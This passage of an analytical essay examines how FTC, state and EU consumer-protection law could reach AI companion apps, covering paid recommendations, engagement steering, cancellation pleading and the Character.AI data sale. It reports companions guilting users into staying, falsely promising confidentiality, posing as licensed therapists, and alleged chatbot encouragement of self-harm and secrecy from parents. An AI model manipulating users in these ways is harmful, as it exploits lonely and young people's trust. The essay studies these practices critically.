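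In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked regulators to investigate therapist characters, some claiming to hold professional licences, on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Texas attorney general is investigating Character.AI over allegedly deceptive mental health services for children. The platforms can point out that users created many of these characters and that the app labels them as fiction. Under the 1983 letter, however, a routine disclaimer may not cure a deceptive message, and a character that offers a licence number directly contradicts the label.

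A company that promises its AI companion will relieve loneliness needs evidence to support the claim. Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, describes in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* how the agency handled Workado, a company that had advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate although its own testing had found 53.2% accuracy on non-academic writing. Based on the trials so far, a companion company could defend a promise of temporary relief but not of lasting relief. Telling users that the companion is an AI would not make up for the missing evidence.

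The FTC is cautious about bringing deception cases over inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. Users can judge whether a conversation with an AI companion was comforting, but it is harder for them to know whether a year of conversations has left them lonelier than they would otherwise have been. The market is therefore unlikely to correct a false claim about a companion's long-term effect on loneliness.

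### Fake profiles on dating sites

The closest precedents come from dating sites that used invented or suspicious admirers to sell subscriptions.

JDI Dating, an English company, ran 18 dating sites. Someone who set up a free profile soon received messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby, but had to pay to reply. Many came from "Virtual Cupids", profiles JDI had made up. JDI marked these profiles only with a small "VC" symbol, which the FTC alleged users were unlikely to notice or understand. The FTC accused JDI of falsely representing the messages as coming from real people and of renewing subscriptions without proper consent. JDI settled in October 2014, agreeing to pay $616,165 and stop both practices.

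Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, used fake profiles of women to get men to pay to communicate with them. In 2016, after hackers had exposed the accounts of some 36 million users, the FTC and a group of states sued the site's operators, alleging that it had deceived customers about both the women and its data security. The operators agreed to a judgment of $17.5 million but paid only about $1.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

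In the 2019 case against Match, by contrast, scammers had written the messages. According to the FTC, Match had flagged the senders as probable frauds and withheld their messages from paying subscribers, yet still emailed non-subscribers that somebody was interested in them. Over about two years, by the FTC's count, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within a day of receiving such an email. In 2022 a judge dismissed these claims under Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. Match settled the remaining claims, about a misleading guarantee and its billing and cancellation practices, for $14 million in August 2025.

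None of these cases produced a ruling that using fake admirers is deceptive, since two settled and Match won on that point. They still show what the FTC considers deceptive, and JDI's symbol is an example of a disclosure too obscure to count. Section 230 would probably protect a companion company less than it protected Match, because the company's own model writes the messages. The defence would be more plausible for the parts of a character that a user wrote.

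The dating customers had paid to meet someone who did not exist, whereas most companion users know that the companion is not a real person. The cases therefore apply most directly to companions that pass as human, or to social apps that mix AI characters with real members without making clear which is which.

The FTC also now finds it harder to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the agency from using the provision it had long relied on to get refunds through the courts, as Figueroa notes. For a first offence of simple deception, the most likely result is an order to stop. Some companies may also have little money left to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, according to Phillips.

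### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint with the FTC against Luka, the maker of Replika. They alleged that Luka had faked testimonials, misrepresented research on the app's benefits and made health claims it could not support. They also objected to design choices such as sending intimate messages early in the relationship and offering upgrades during emotional or sexual conversations.

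The testimonials and research claims fit the deception test well, because the FTC could check them against Luka's records and the published studies. The design allegations are harder to fit, because an upgrade offer can be badly timed and exploitative without telling the user anything false.

The FTC has announced no case against Luka. It does not have to act on outside complaints or reply to them, and its investigations are usually confidential, so the lack of an announcement is little evidence about the merits. In September 2025 it opened its inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies to provide information, but Luka was not among them. Mufarrige describes the inquiry as a study of how companies monitor harm to children and teenagers, and stresses that it should not hold back innovation. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, in a case about age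 checks and the handling of personal data, not false advertising.

### Selling through a trusted character

American television has a rule against using children's affection for a character to sell them things. Since 1974 the US broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has discouraged "host selling", in which a character from a children's programme appears in an advertisement during or right next to that programme. If a station allows this, the FCC can count the whole programme as advertising, which puts the station over the legal limit for children's programmes of 10.5 minutes of advertising an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays.

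The FCC reasoned that young children trust these characters and have difficulty telling a programme from an advertisement. The agency does not have to show that any child was confused or bought the product. The restriction is narrow, because the character can still advertise at another time of day.

The rule does not apply to apps, but its principle would restrict companions more than television characters. A television character can sell cereal an hour after its show, but a companion is in character whenever a child uses it, so separating the character from the selling would mean it could never advertise to a child in its own voice. A legislature would be better placed than the FTC to impose such a ban. When the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children in 1978, critics mocked it as a "national nanny" and Congress curbed its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC's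 National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts.

The FTC treats an advertisement to an audience of any age as deceptive if its format hides that it is an advertisement. It took this position in 1968 on a newspaper column that described local restaurants but was paid promotion. In a 1976 case, encyclopedia salespeople got into people's homes by posing as researchers. The FTC's order required them to present a card stating their purpose before they went in. The deception was unlawful even if the customer learned the truth before buying.

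People who are paid to recommend a product must disclose the payment if the audience would not expect it. Since 2023, the FTC's guidance on endorsements has covered endorsers who merely appear to be people, such as virtual influencers. A rule that took effect in October 2024 also prohibits testimonials from customers who do not exist, and companies that knowingly use such testimonials face financial penalties.

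### An advertisement in the middle of an intimate conversation

Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she feels ugly and is dreading her sister's wedding. The companion comforts her and then recommends a face cream whose maker has paid for the mention. If nothing identifies the recommendation as advertising, it is deceptive under the FTC's existing policy, even if everything the companion says about the cream is true. The FTC would not need to show that the cream was bad or that she was vulnerable. If the companion adds that it uses the cream itself, the company may also have broken the rule on fake testimonials.

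Figueroa argues that the law should keep advertising out of companions' dialogue altogether, even though a "paid advertisement" label might satisfy the FTC. On this view, people approach these conversations expecting care, and a companion's concerned tone signals that they can lower their guard. An advertisement in the same tone exploits that trust and distorts the whole conversation, not just one message. Figueroa adds that the cost of each purchase may look trivial but is not trivial when added up across millions of users. The California and New York companion laws do not deal with such advertising.

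The FTC's own guidance offers some support for this. In the 1960s, the agency warned that an advertisement could imitate a news article so closely that the word "advertisement" would become meaningless. A paid recommendation that follows naturally from a confession may be just as hard to label.

Figueroa's account of what users expect is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than a survey. Users of apps that constantly sell outfits and upgrades may be more aware that they are being sold to than Figueroa assumes. The article also describes Joe Camel as a case about selling disguised as children's entertainment, but the FTC did not charge that.

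A ban on third-party advertising in the character's voice still seems justified, mainly because it would burden companies so little. They could show labelled advertisements elsewhere on the screen, much as OpenAI said it would when it announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026. Figueroa acknowledges that companion apps have not yet fully adopted advertising inside conversations, so a ban now would disrupt few businesses.

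Companions already promote their own upgrades, though. Figueroa describes a test in which Replika, set to friendship mode, told the researcher Claire Boine after only sixteen messages that it missed her, and offered a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, suggestive picture and asked her to subscribe to see it clearly. The subscription screen was Replika's own, so Boine could hardly have been misled about who was selling. But the offer of a selfie looked like affection and began a sales pitch, much like the encyclopedia salespeople's approach. A regulator could require the app to state the price before the character offers the picture.

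### The FTC's proposal on steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of deception. It reasoned that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate and useful answers, so a company may be deceiving them if it deliberately "steers" its system towards some other objective without disclosing this. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal, which followed an executive order from President Trump on state AI laws. The proposal mainly concerns ideology, and its leading example is a Colorado law that the FTC thinks could push companies to alter their models' answers.

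Ordinary mistakes do not count as steering, and neither does blocking illegal content, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). A company can steer its model lawfully if it prominently informs users, and the disclosure must be more prominent the further the steering departs from what users expect.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. A final version would state how the FTC interprets Section 5 but would not create new law, and a court could disagree with that interpretation.

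Critics object that the FTC is treating editorial choice as fraud. Techdirt argues that "steering" is what the Supreme Court calls editing, which the Constitution protects, and that the FTC has not identified any deceived consumer. It notes that the agency declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news coverage itself. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, also object to the government deciding what is true. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) adds that the FTC's proposal is wrong about how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

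These objections are persuasive where the FTC would have to decide which answer to a political question is undistorted, but weaker where the hidden objective is commercial. If a company trains a companion to keep people talking, a regulator can compare the training records with what the company told its users, without ruling on whether any opinion is true.

The proposal's reasoning could probably apply to such a companion. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes it as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", and engagement is an objective. A man might ask his companion whether to go to a friend's party or stay in and chat. If the company has rewarded the model for continued conversation, "stay with me" may serve the company while sounding like a friend's advice. He can't allow for that bias unless he knows about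 it. Meta and Chai have described their engagement training in research papers, but few users will have read them.

The FTC would still have to adapt the theory, which assumes that people expect accurate and objective answers from AI, because people don't use Replika for objectivity. The agency would need evidence that users expect a companion's advice to be for their benefit, and an advertisement promising that it is "always on your side" would help. The company would answer that everyone knows apps are designed to hold their attention. It could also dispute materiality. Mufarrige suggests that promises about privacy may be less material than promises about price, because people often don't choose products based on privacy, and a company could say the same about how it trained its model. An experiment could settle much of this by telling half of an app's users about the engagement training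 and testing whether they use or pay for the app differently from the other half.

If the FTC won, the company could comply by displaying a sentence such as "We train our characters to keep you chatting", without changing anything else. The disclosure might make some users more sceptical of a companion's advice, but it would probably do little against replies that keep users from leaving by making them curious.

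## Unfairness law and dark patterns in the United States

When an AI companion pressures users without making false statements, the FTC can still argue that the practice is unfair, but it must prove substantial injury.

### Where the test came from

The FTC Act has prohibited unfair practices towards consumers since 1938, but Congress left "unfair" undefined because it expected any list of bad practices to go out of date. The FTC first set out criteria in a 1964 rule on cigarette advertising, which said it would consider whether a practice injured consumers, offended public policy or was unethical. The Supreme Court quoted these criteria with apparent approval in 1972, and the FTC took that to mean that any one of them could be enough to make a practice unfair.

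In 1978 the FTC tested this reading when its staff proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand what advertising is for, and advertisements for the most sugary foods aimed at older children. J. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau in the early 2000s, said in a 2003 speech that the staff's case rested on the claim that the advertising was immoral and on general policies for protecting children. Congress at one point refused to fund the FTC, which closed for several days. Congress then barred the agency from using unfairness in new rules to restrict advertising, and did not reauthorise the agency for fourteen years.

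Beales was a critic of the proposal, but its weakness was real. The staff themselves concluded in 1981 that very young children do not understand advertising. They also concluded that no workable rule could protect these children without removing advertisements from everyone else's programmes. This obstacle is smaller for companions, because an app talks to one user at a time and can treat a child differently if it knows the user's age.

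In December 1980, while Congress was still angry with it, the FTC wrote to two senators to explain what it would treat as unfair. The injury must be substantial, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The FTC would no longer use immorality as a separate ground for unfairness. Congress wrote the three-part test into the statute in 1994 and added that public policy could not be the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

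In its 1980 letter, the FTC wrote that emotional impact and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". Its example was an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes, which is very different from grief or dependence. In a footnote, the FTC allowed that emotional effects might count in an extreme case "where tangible injury could be clearly demonstrated", and cited the law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. The FTC could therefore count an AI companion's emotional effects, but it would probably have to link them to something more concrete, such as lost sleep or self-harm.

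Two FTC cases from the 1980s indicate that an injury can be "substantial" if it is small but affects many people, or if it is rare but severe. Orkin, a pest-control company, had promised customers a fixed annual fee for life and then raised it on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost only about seven dollars a year, but the FTC counted the total, which exceeded $7.5 million. In *International Harvester*, fuel could spurt out of a tractor and burn the driver. Fewer than one tractor in 100,000 was involved in such an accident, but the injuries were grave, a warning would have cost the company almost nothing, and farmers had no other way to learn of the risk. The FTC found the company's failure to warn unfair, though not deceptive.

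### Fortnite and Amazon Prime

The FTC's largest dark-pattern cases concerned a video game and a delivery subscription. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two FTC complaints. Of that, $245 million settled the dark-pattern complaint and went towards refunds.

Epic Games' *Fortnite* is free to play and sells outfits and dances for its characters. According to the FTC, its buttons were arranged so confusingly that players bought things while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or look at an item. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency with a parent's saved card without the parent's approval. When customers disputed charges with their card companies, Epic locked their accounts, so they lost everything else they had paid for. The FTC charged that both the unauthorised billing and the lockouts were unfair. Epic had to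 get clear consent before charging anyone and stop locking out people who disputed a charge.

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership. It alleged that Amazon had signed people up without their informed consent by making the option to join prominent at checkout and the option to decline hard to find. Members who wanted to leave had to go through a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process, which Amazon had simplified shortly before the suit.

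In its case against Amazon over Prime subscriptions, the FTC argued that charging people without consent was unfair. It also relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers of subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Act by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Days into the trial, Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime, make cancelling as easy as joining, and pay for an independent supervisor.

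The injury in both cases was money that people had not meant to spend. Epic and Amazon could look up every charge, and the FTC could add them up. Amazon's refunds were based partly on how little people had used Prime, a simple test of who had not wanted it. Members who had signed up through the disputed pages and used Prime's benefits no more than three times in a year automatically received up to $51.

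That test would give the opposite of the correct result for an AI companion. A user harmed by a manipulative character may be the one who talks to it for five hours a day, and the company would cite those hours as proof that he likes it.

The penalties didn't come from unfairness law either. Amazon paid its $1 billion under the 2010 Act, and Epic paid its other $275 million under the law protecting children's data online. As with deception, a first offence that breaks no other rule generally brings no fine. The 2010 Act is already a better tool than unfairness law against a companion app with a confusing subscription page, but no comparable federal statute covers a companion that pressures people to keep talking.

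The second Epic complaint is also the closest the FTC has come to addressing psychological harm. The FTC alleged that Epic had acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat by default and matching children and teenagers with strangers, some of whom bullied or threatened them or exposed them to talk of suicide. Epic agreed to turn chat off by default for young players. The case is a useful but limited precedent for default settings on companions, such as notifications at night. Epic settled, so no court considered whether the unfairness theory was sound. The penalty was for the privacy violations, so nobody had to put a monetary value on the distress.

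### Cancelling and saying goodnight

Suppose a man who pays $20 a month for an AI companion taps "cancel", and the character appears instead of a confirmation. She says she thought they were happy and asks what she did wrong. He has to answer three times before the app shows him the real cancel button. Some people give up and pay for another month.

The FTC could measure this injury with the company's own records. Suppose 50,000 subscribers paying $20 a month try to cancel each month, and the companion's pleading makes a tenth of them stay one month longer. The pleading then costs subscribers $100,000 a month. The company could measure the share who stay because of the plea by removing it for a random half of the users who try to cancel. Each subscriber's loss would be small, but larger than what each of Orkin's customers lost.

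The company would argue that anyone can avoid the charge by persisting with the cancellation. The 1980 letter addresses this fairly directly, since it targets sellers who create or exploit an obstacle to people's free choice. A subscriber may benefit from knowing that cancelling will erase two years of shared memories, but the app can tell him so in one sentence beside a working cancel button. The FTC would have a good case under both the unfairness test and the 2010 Act.

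A plea to stay would be harder to challenge if the character said only once that she would miss the user and the cancel button was in plain view. It would then resemble the discount that a phone company offers a departing customer. The FTC considered restricting such offers in its 2024 "click to cancel" rule but dropped the idea, and an appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required rulemaking step.

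Now suppose the man doesn't want to cancel. When he types "goodnight" at 11:30 p.m., the companion tells him she hates being alone in the dark and asks him to stay. He stays, at no extra charge.

The FTC's case for injury would have to start with the user's lost time. In the farewell experiments, the most effective tactic kept people in the app for about 80 extra seconds, which would add up to about eight hours a year if it happened every night. Courts have treated lost time as an injury. In a 2010 case against Neovi, whose website let fraudsters write cheques on other people's bank accounts, an appeals court counted the time and trouble it took victims to get their money back. But those victims had not chosen to use Neovi, whereas this user opened the app because he enjoys it and might say he valued the extra time.

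He might also say that he stayed out of guilt and that he was tired at work the next day. The guilt alone would not ordinarily count as injury. The tiredness might, if the FTC could show that it was common among users and that the pleading caused it. No published experiment has tested this.

It is also hard to argue that the user could not reasonably have avoided the injury, since he only had to close the app. Beales argued that when consumers could have chosen differently and did not, the FTC should respect their choice, and that Congress should decide whether to ban things like fast food. This argument is strong for an adult who occasionally stays up late. It is much weaker for a thirteen-year-old, or when the company can see from its logs that a user has tried and failed to leave every night for a month. The FTC's 1980 letter covers "undue influence" over highly susceptible buyers, such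 as cancer patients sold fake cures, but the FTC said it would apply this only to practices close to coercion that cause significant injury.

The question of benefits is easier for the FTC than it looks, because the right comparison is between the companion and the same companion without the pleading. Comfort that users would get either way doesn't offset the harm from the pleading. The Flourish app already does without it. The remaining benefit is the pleasure some users take in being missed, which an optional setting would preserve.

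Under *International Harvester*, the FTC may not have to prove a large average harm. If a chatbot's pleas to stay at bedtime very occasionally contribute to a disaster for someone in crisis, and removing them costs almost nothing, even a rare injury could outweigh the benefits. But a breakdown is far harder to trace to a chatbot's pleas than a burn is to a tractor's fuel cap. On present evidence, the FTC would probably lose a case over bedtime pleading if the users were adults. With children, it would have a reasonable chance if it could document lost sleep.

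Companions can also use affection to sell more, and the oldest precedents involve similar tactics. The 1980 letter cites a 1972 case about an Arthur Murray dance studio, whose teams of salesmen put emotional pressure on customers and would not let them leave the room until they signed a contract. The FTC's order limited how much a customer could owe the studio at any one time to $1,500. A well-known Florida lawsuit involved gentler tactics. Audrey Vokes, a 51-year-old widow, bought 2,302 hours of lessons for about $31,000 while her instructors praised a talent she did not have. In 1968 an appeals court let her sue for misrepresentation.

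The dance studios sold companionship as well as lessons, and many customers presumably enjoyed both. The $1,500 limit on their contracts did not require anyone to decide how warmly an instructor could talk to a widowed customer. A spending cap on a companion app would have the same advantage, and it would prevent financial losses, which the FTC already knows how to measure.

### The FTC's information orders

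The FTC has not yet brought an unfairness case over a companion's emotional tactics. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to provide information for a study, which it can do without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Probes AI Companion Chatbots for Risks to Minors* (2025) lists the recipients as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release.

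Honest answers from the companies about engagement and character approval would settle much of the uncertainty about who designs the manipulation and how much money it makes. But the study is about children and teenagers, so it may not cover the effects on lonely adults, and few dedicated companion apps received orders.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings in the fifteen months since. This is normal for the agency, which sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companions would arrive in mid-2029. The products will have changed a great deal by then, and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is already bankrupt.

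A separate FTC investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies has attracted more attention. CBS News reported it on 30 September (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026) and later reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation seems to concern the dangers of the most capable models, so it probably won't resolve much about companionship.

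### The states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC and have some legal advantages. Every state has its own consumer protection law, and most let the state seek a penalty for each violation, even on a first offence. States also define unfairness differently. Courts in Connecticut, for example, still use the 1964 criteria, under which a practice can be unfair because it is unethical or oppressive. A plea that exploits a lonely person fits those criteria better than it fits the FTC's current test.

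On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida also sued the company in 2026. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which won users' trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to hurt themselves or others. They also argue that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the health of the whole community. States have used the same theory against opioid makers.

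ChatGPT is not sold as a companion, but Arizona's suit against OpenAI includes complaints about its persona. The state alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends the same things, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. If the state can prove a pattern of such behavior, it will have evidence of isolation, which is a more specific harm than lost time.

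OpenAI responds that it has built protections for teenagers, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day. Those figures are a fair reply to any claim that ChatGPT harms the typical teenager, but the complaints are about the few who confide in it for hours, and the figures provide little information about them.

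The suits are only weeks old, and the states have not yet had to prove their claims. Besides penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, the states want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can make them safe. They also cite OpenAI's agents hacking into other companies. A judge sceptical of those demands could still order changes to how ChatGPT talks to children, but combining these issues makes a clear ruling on emotional design less likely.

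### What Meta's cases established

The states are following an approach that worked against Meta, which they had accused of building Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked and of misleading families about the dangers. They tried to get around Section 230, the law that protected Match, by attacking Meta's own design choices and statements.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The law prohibits "unconscionable" practices, which take advantage of a person's lack of knowledge, experience or capacity to a grossly unfair degree. This test suits a case about an AI companion and a lonely fourteen-year-old better than the federal test does, because it covers how the company exploited a weakness as well as what the victim lost.

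Then in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement, which ended a trial over social media addiction among teenagers and resolved claims by nearly every state. It promised stronger safety measures for children on both platforms. The measures bind only Meta, but Levy notes that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

The settlement shows that nearly all the states acting together can get a very rich company to make large changes. It doesn't establish that the features harmed children or that a court would call them unfair, just as the tobacco settlement didn't prove the case against Joe Camel. The states also had years of Meta's internal research. Their method depends on a defendant with billions to lose, which OpenAI has but most companion app companies don't.

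### Character.AI's chats for sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its most sensitive assets included users' conversations with its characters. According to a US Justice Department filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the platform has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day there. That is many times longer than participants talked in any of the randomised trials, and it explains why the company knows so much about its users.

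Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they told the court that the states' earlier investigation of Character.AI had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. They also noted that the company's limits on what minors can do are voluntary, so a new owner could lift them. A new owner could just as easily drop a voluntary promise to make characters less clingy.

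The states had set nine conditions for a sale, but Character.ai's draft contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). In mid-November, the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm created the day before. The deal depended on a court order transferring users' chats without their further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

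By then the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, and it formally objected to the sale. The platform held the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale also included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the agreement neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor barred it from passing the data on. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), from Oregon's justice department, explains that the buyer would not have had to honour deletion requests either.

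Bankruptcy law has dealt with this problem since 2000, when the online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. A company whose privacy policy forbids such a transfer needs the court's approval, and an independent ombudsman must advise the judge first. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. The court agreed, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

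Users were told about privacy by the characters as well as by the written policy. The Consumer Federation of America wrote to the judge that characters on the platform had reassured people in its tests, one of them saying, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." It enclosed a January 2026 study in which all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters told a researcher that the conversation was confidential (Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*). A persona that invites users to confide in it and promises secrecy gathers information its owner can sell. Deception law covers the promise itself, but the FTC has also treated the misuse of intimate information as unfair. In 2023 it made BetterHelp, an online counselling service, pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' data with advertisers.

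The auction ended on better terms than the states had feared. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), the company said that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the technology. Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete them by the end of the month.

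Excluding minors' accounts from the sale meets one of the states' main demands, but it cannot remove teenagers who registered as adults. The sale also includes the company's models, which the Consumer Federation argues contain users' conversations because the company trained them on the chats. Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Such an order here could destroy most of what the buyer is paying for.

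Character.AI replies that this is not a sale to a data broker, and that the chats have to move so that users can keep their characters and histories. The second point deserves some weight, because many users grieved when Replika altered its characters overnight, and deleting every conversation could cause similar grief among people who rely on Character.AI. The obvious answer is to let each adult choose whether to move their chats or delete them. The buyer would lose some users, probably including many who had forgotten they had an account.

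## European law on unfair commercial practices and manipulative AI

Under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority usually has to show that a company's conduct is likely to distort people's decisions, but it does not have to prove substantial injury. That makes the Directive promising for regulating AI companions, because there is much better evidence that their tactics change behaviour than that they do serious harm.

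The Directive applies to whatever a company does to promote, sell or supply a product, before or after the sale, so it can cover what a companion writes to a paying subscriber. The European Commission considers that the Directive also covers free apps that make money from users' data or attention. National authorities and courts enforce the rules through the laws each member state has passed to implement them.

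### From the blacklist to the general clause

An authority can start with the Directive's blacklist, an annex of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The list originally had 31 entries, and the EU has since added more. When a company's conduct matches an entry, the authority doesn't have to show that the conduct influenced anyone.

Some entries on the list could apply to companions. One prohibits false claims that a product can cure illnesses. It would cover an app that falsely promises to cure depression, but probably not one that promises to cure loneliness, which is not an illness. Another prohibits sellers from posing as consumers or hiding that they are acting for a business. A company would do this if its companion pretended to be a human admirer and asked for paid gifts. The list also prohibits advertisements that directly urge children to buy. In 2024 the Dutch consumer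 authority fined Epic Games €1.1 million over *Fortnite*, partly because the game's shop showed children messages such as "Get it now".

If a practice is not on the blacklist in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority can still argue that it is misleading or aggressive. A misleading practice gives people false information or leaves out something they need to know, including the fact that a message is advertising. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. Either kind must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a transactional decision, such as buying or keeping a subscription, that they would not otherwise have made.

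The general clause covers unfair conduct that is neither misleading nor aggressive. It prohibits practices that are likely to materially distort consumers' behaviour and that breach "professional diligence", the skill and care people can reasonably expect from an honest business.

| Test | What the authority must show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | The conduct matches an entry | An app falsely claims to cure depression |
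| Misleading practice | False or missing information is likely to change a decision | A character recommends a face cream without revealing that the maker paid for the mention |
| Aggressive practice | Harassment, coercion or undue influence is likely to change a decision | A character uses a user's secrets to stop a cancellation |
| General clause | A breach of professional diligence is likely to distort behaviour | An app sends dozens of suggestive notifications a day by default |

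An authority doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015, the Hungarian cable company UPC had told a customer the wrong end date for his billing period, which left him paying for two services at once. The Court held that one mistake affecting one customer could be a misleading practice. UPC's staff made the false statement in that case, but the same reasoning would make it hard for an AI companion company to dismiss a false statement as a one-off error by its model.

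### Average and vulnerable consumers

The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and so knows that an AI companion is software and that the company behind it wants to make money. But in a 2024 case about insurance that the Italian lender Compass Banca offered alongside loans, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can still impair the average consumer's judgement. An authority could therefore rely on experiments such as the farewell study, in which ordinary adults stayed in a conversation because a hint had made them curious.

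When a company directs a practice at a particular group, the test is how the practice affects the average member of that group. If a company advertises an app as a cure for lonely evenings, the authority can consider how the advertisement affects the average lonely person.

The Directive gives further protection to vulnerable consumers. An identifiable group may be especially susceptible to a practice because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour, and the company could reasonably have foreseen this, the authority judges the practice by its effect on an average member of the group. This would help in a case like that of the New Jersey man who believed that Meta's "Big sis Billie" was real. Most adults would have trusted the AI label, but Meta could have foreseen that a character who insists she is real would mislead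 some people with cognitive impairments.

Loneliness, grief and divorce are not on the Directive's list of reasons for vulnerability. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission treats the list as a set of examples, but the guidance does not bind courts. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, goes further in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), calling for a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. This would suit the regulation of AI companions, since a user who is sensible during the day may be desperate for company late at night. But it could make the law less predictable, because companies would struggle to tell which ordinary persuasion was still lawful.

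### When a companion uses a confidence to stop a cancellation

A woman tells her AI companion that her husband left without saying goodbye. When she taps "cancel" six months later, the companion writes, "You know how it feels when someone just disappears. Please don't do that to me," and she keeps the subscription for another year.

To prove undue influence, an authority would first have to show that the company had a position of power over her. The company controls the character and the cancellation process, and has stored a painful fact about her. The Commission's 2021 guidance supports treating such knowledge as power. One of its examples is a company that detects a teenager's vulnerable mood and times emotional advertising to match.

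The authority would also have to show pressure that significantly limited her ability to make an informed decision. In 2019 the Court of Justice considered customers of the telecoms company Orange Polska who had to sign contracts while a courier waited. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, because undue influence involves forcing the consumer's will through a degree of pressure. But it gave examples of conduct that might qualify, such as a courier warning that he could get a bad evaluation if the customer doesn't sign. Guilt can therefore count as pressure, and the companion's message would make her feel guilty about something far more personal than a courier's evaluation.

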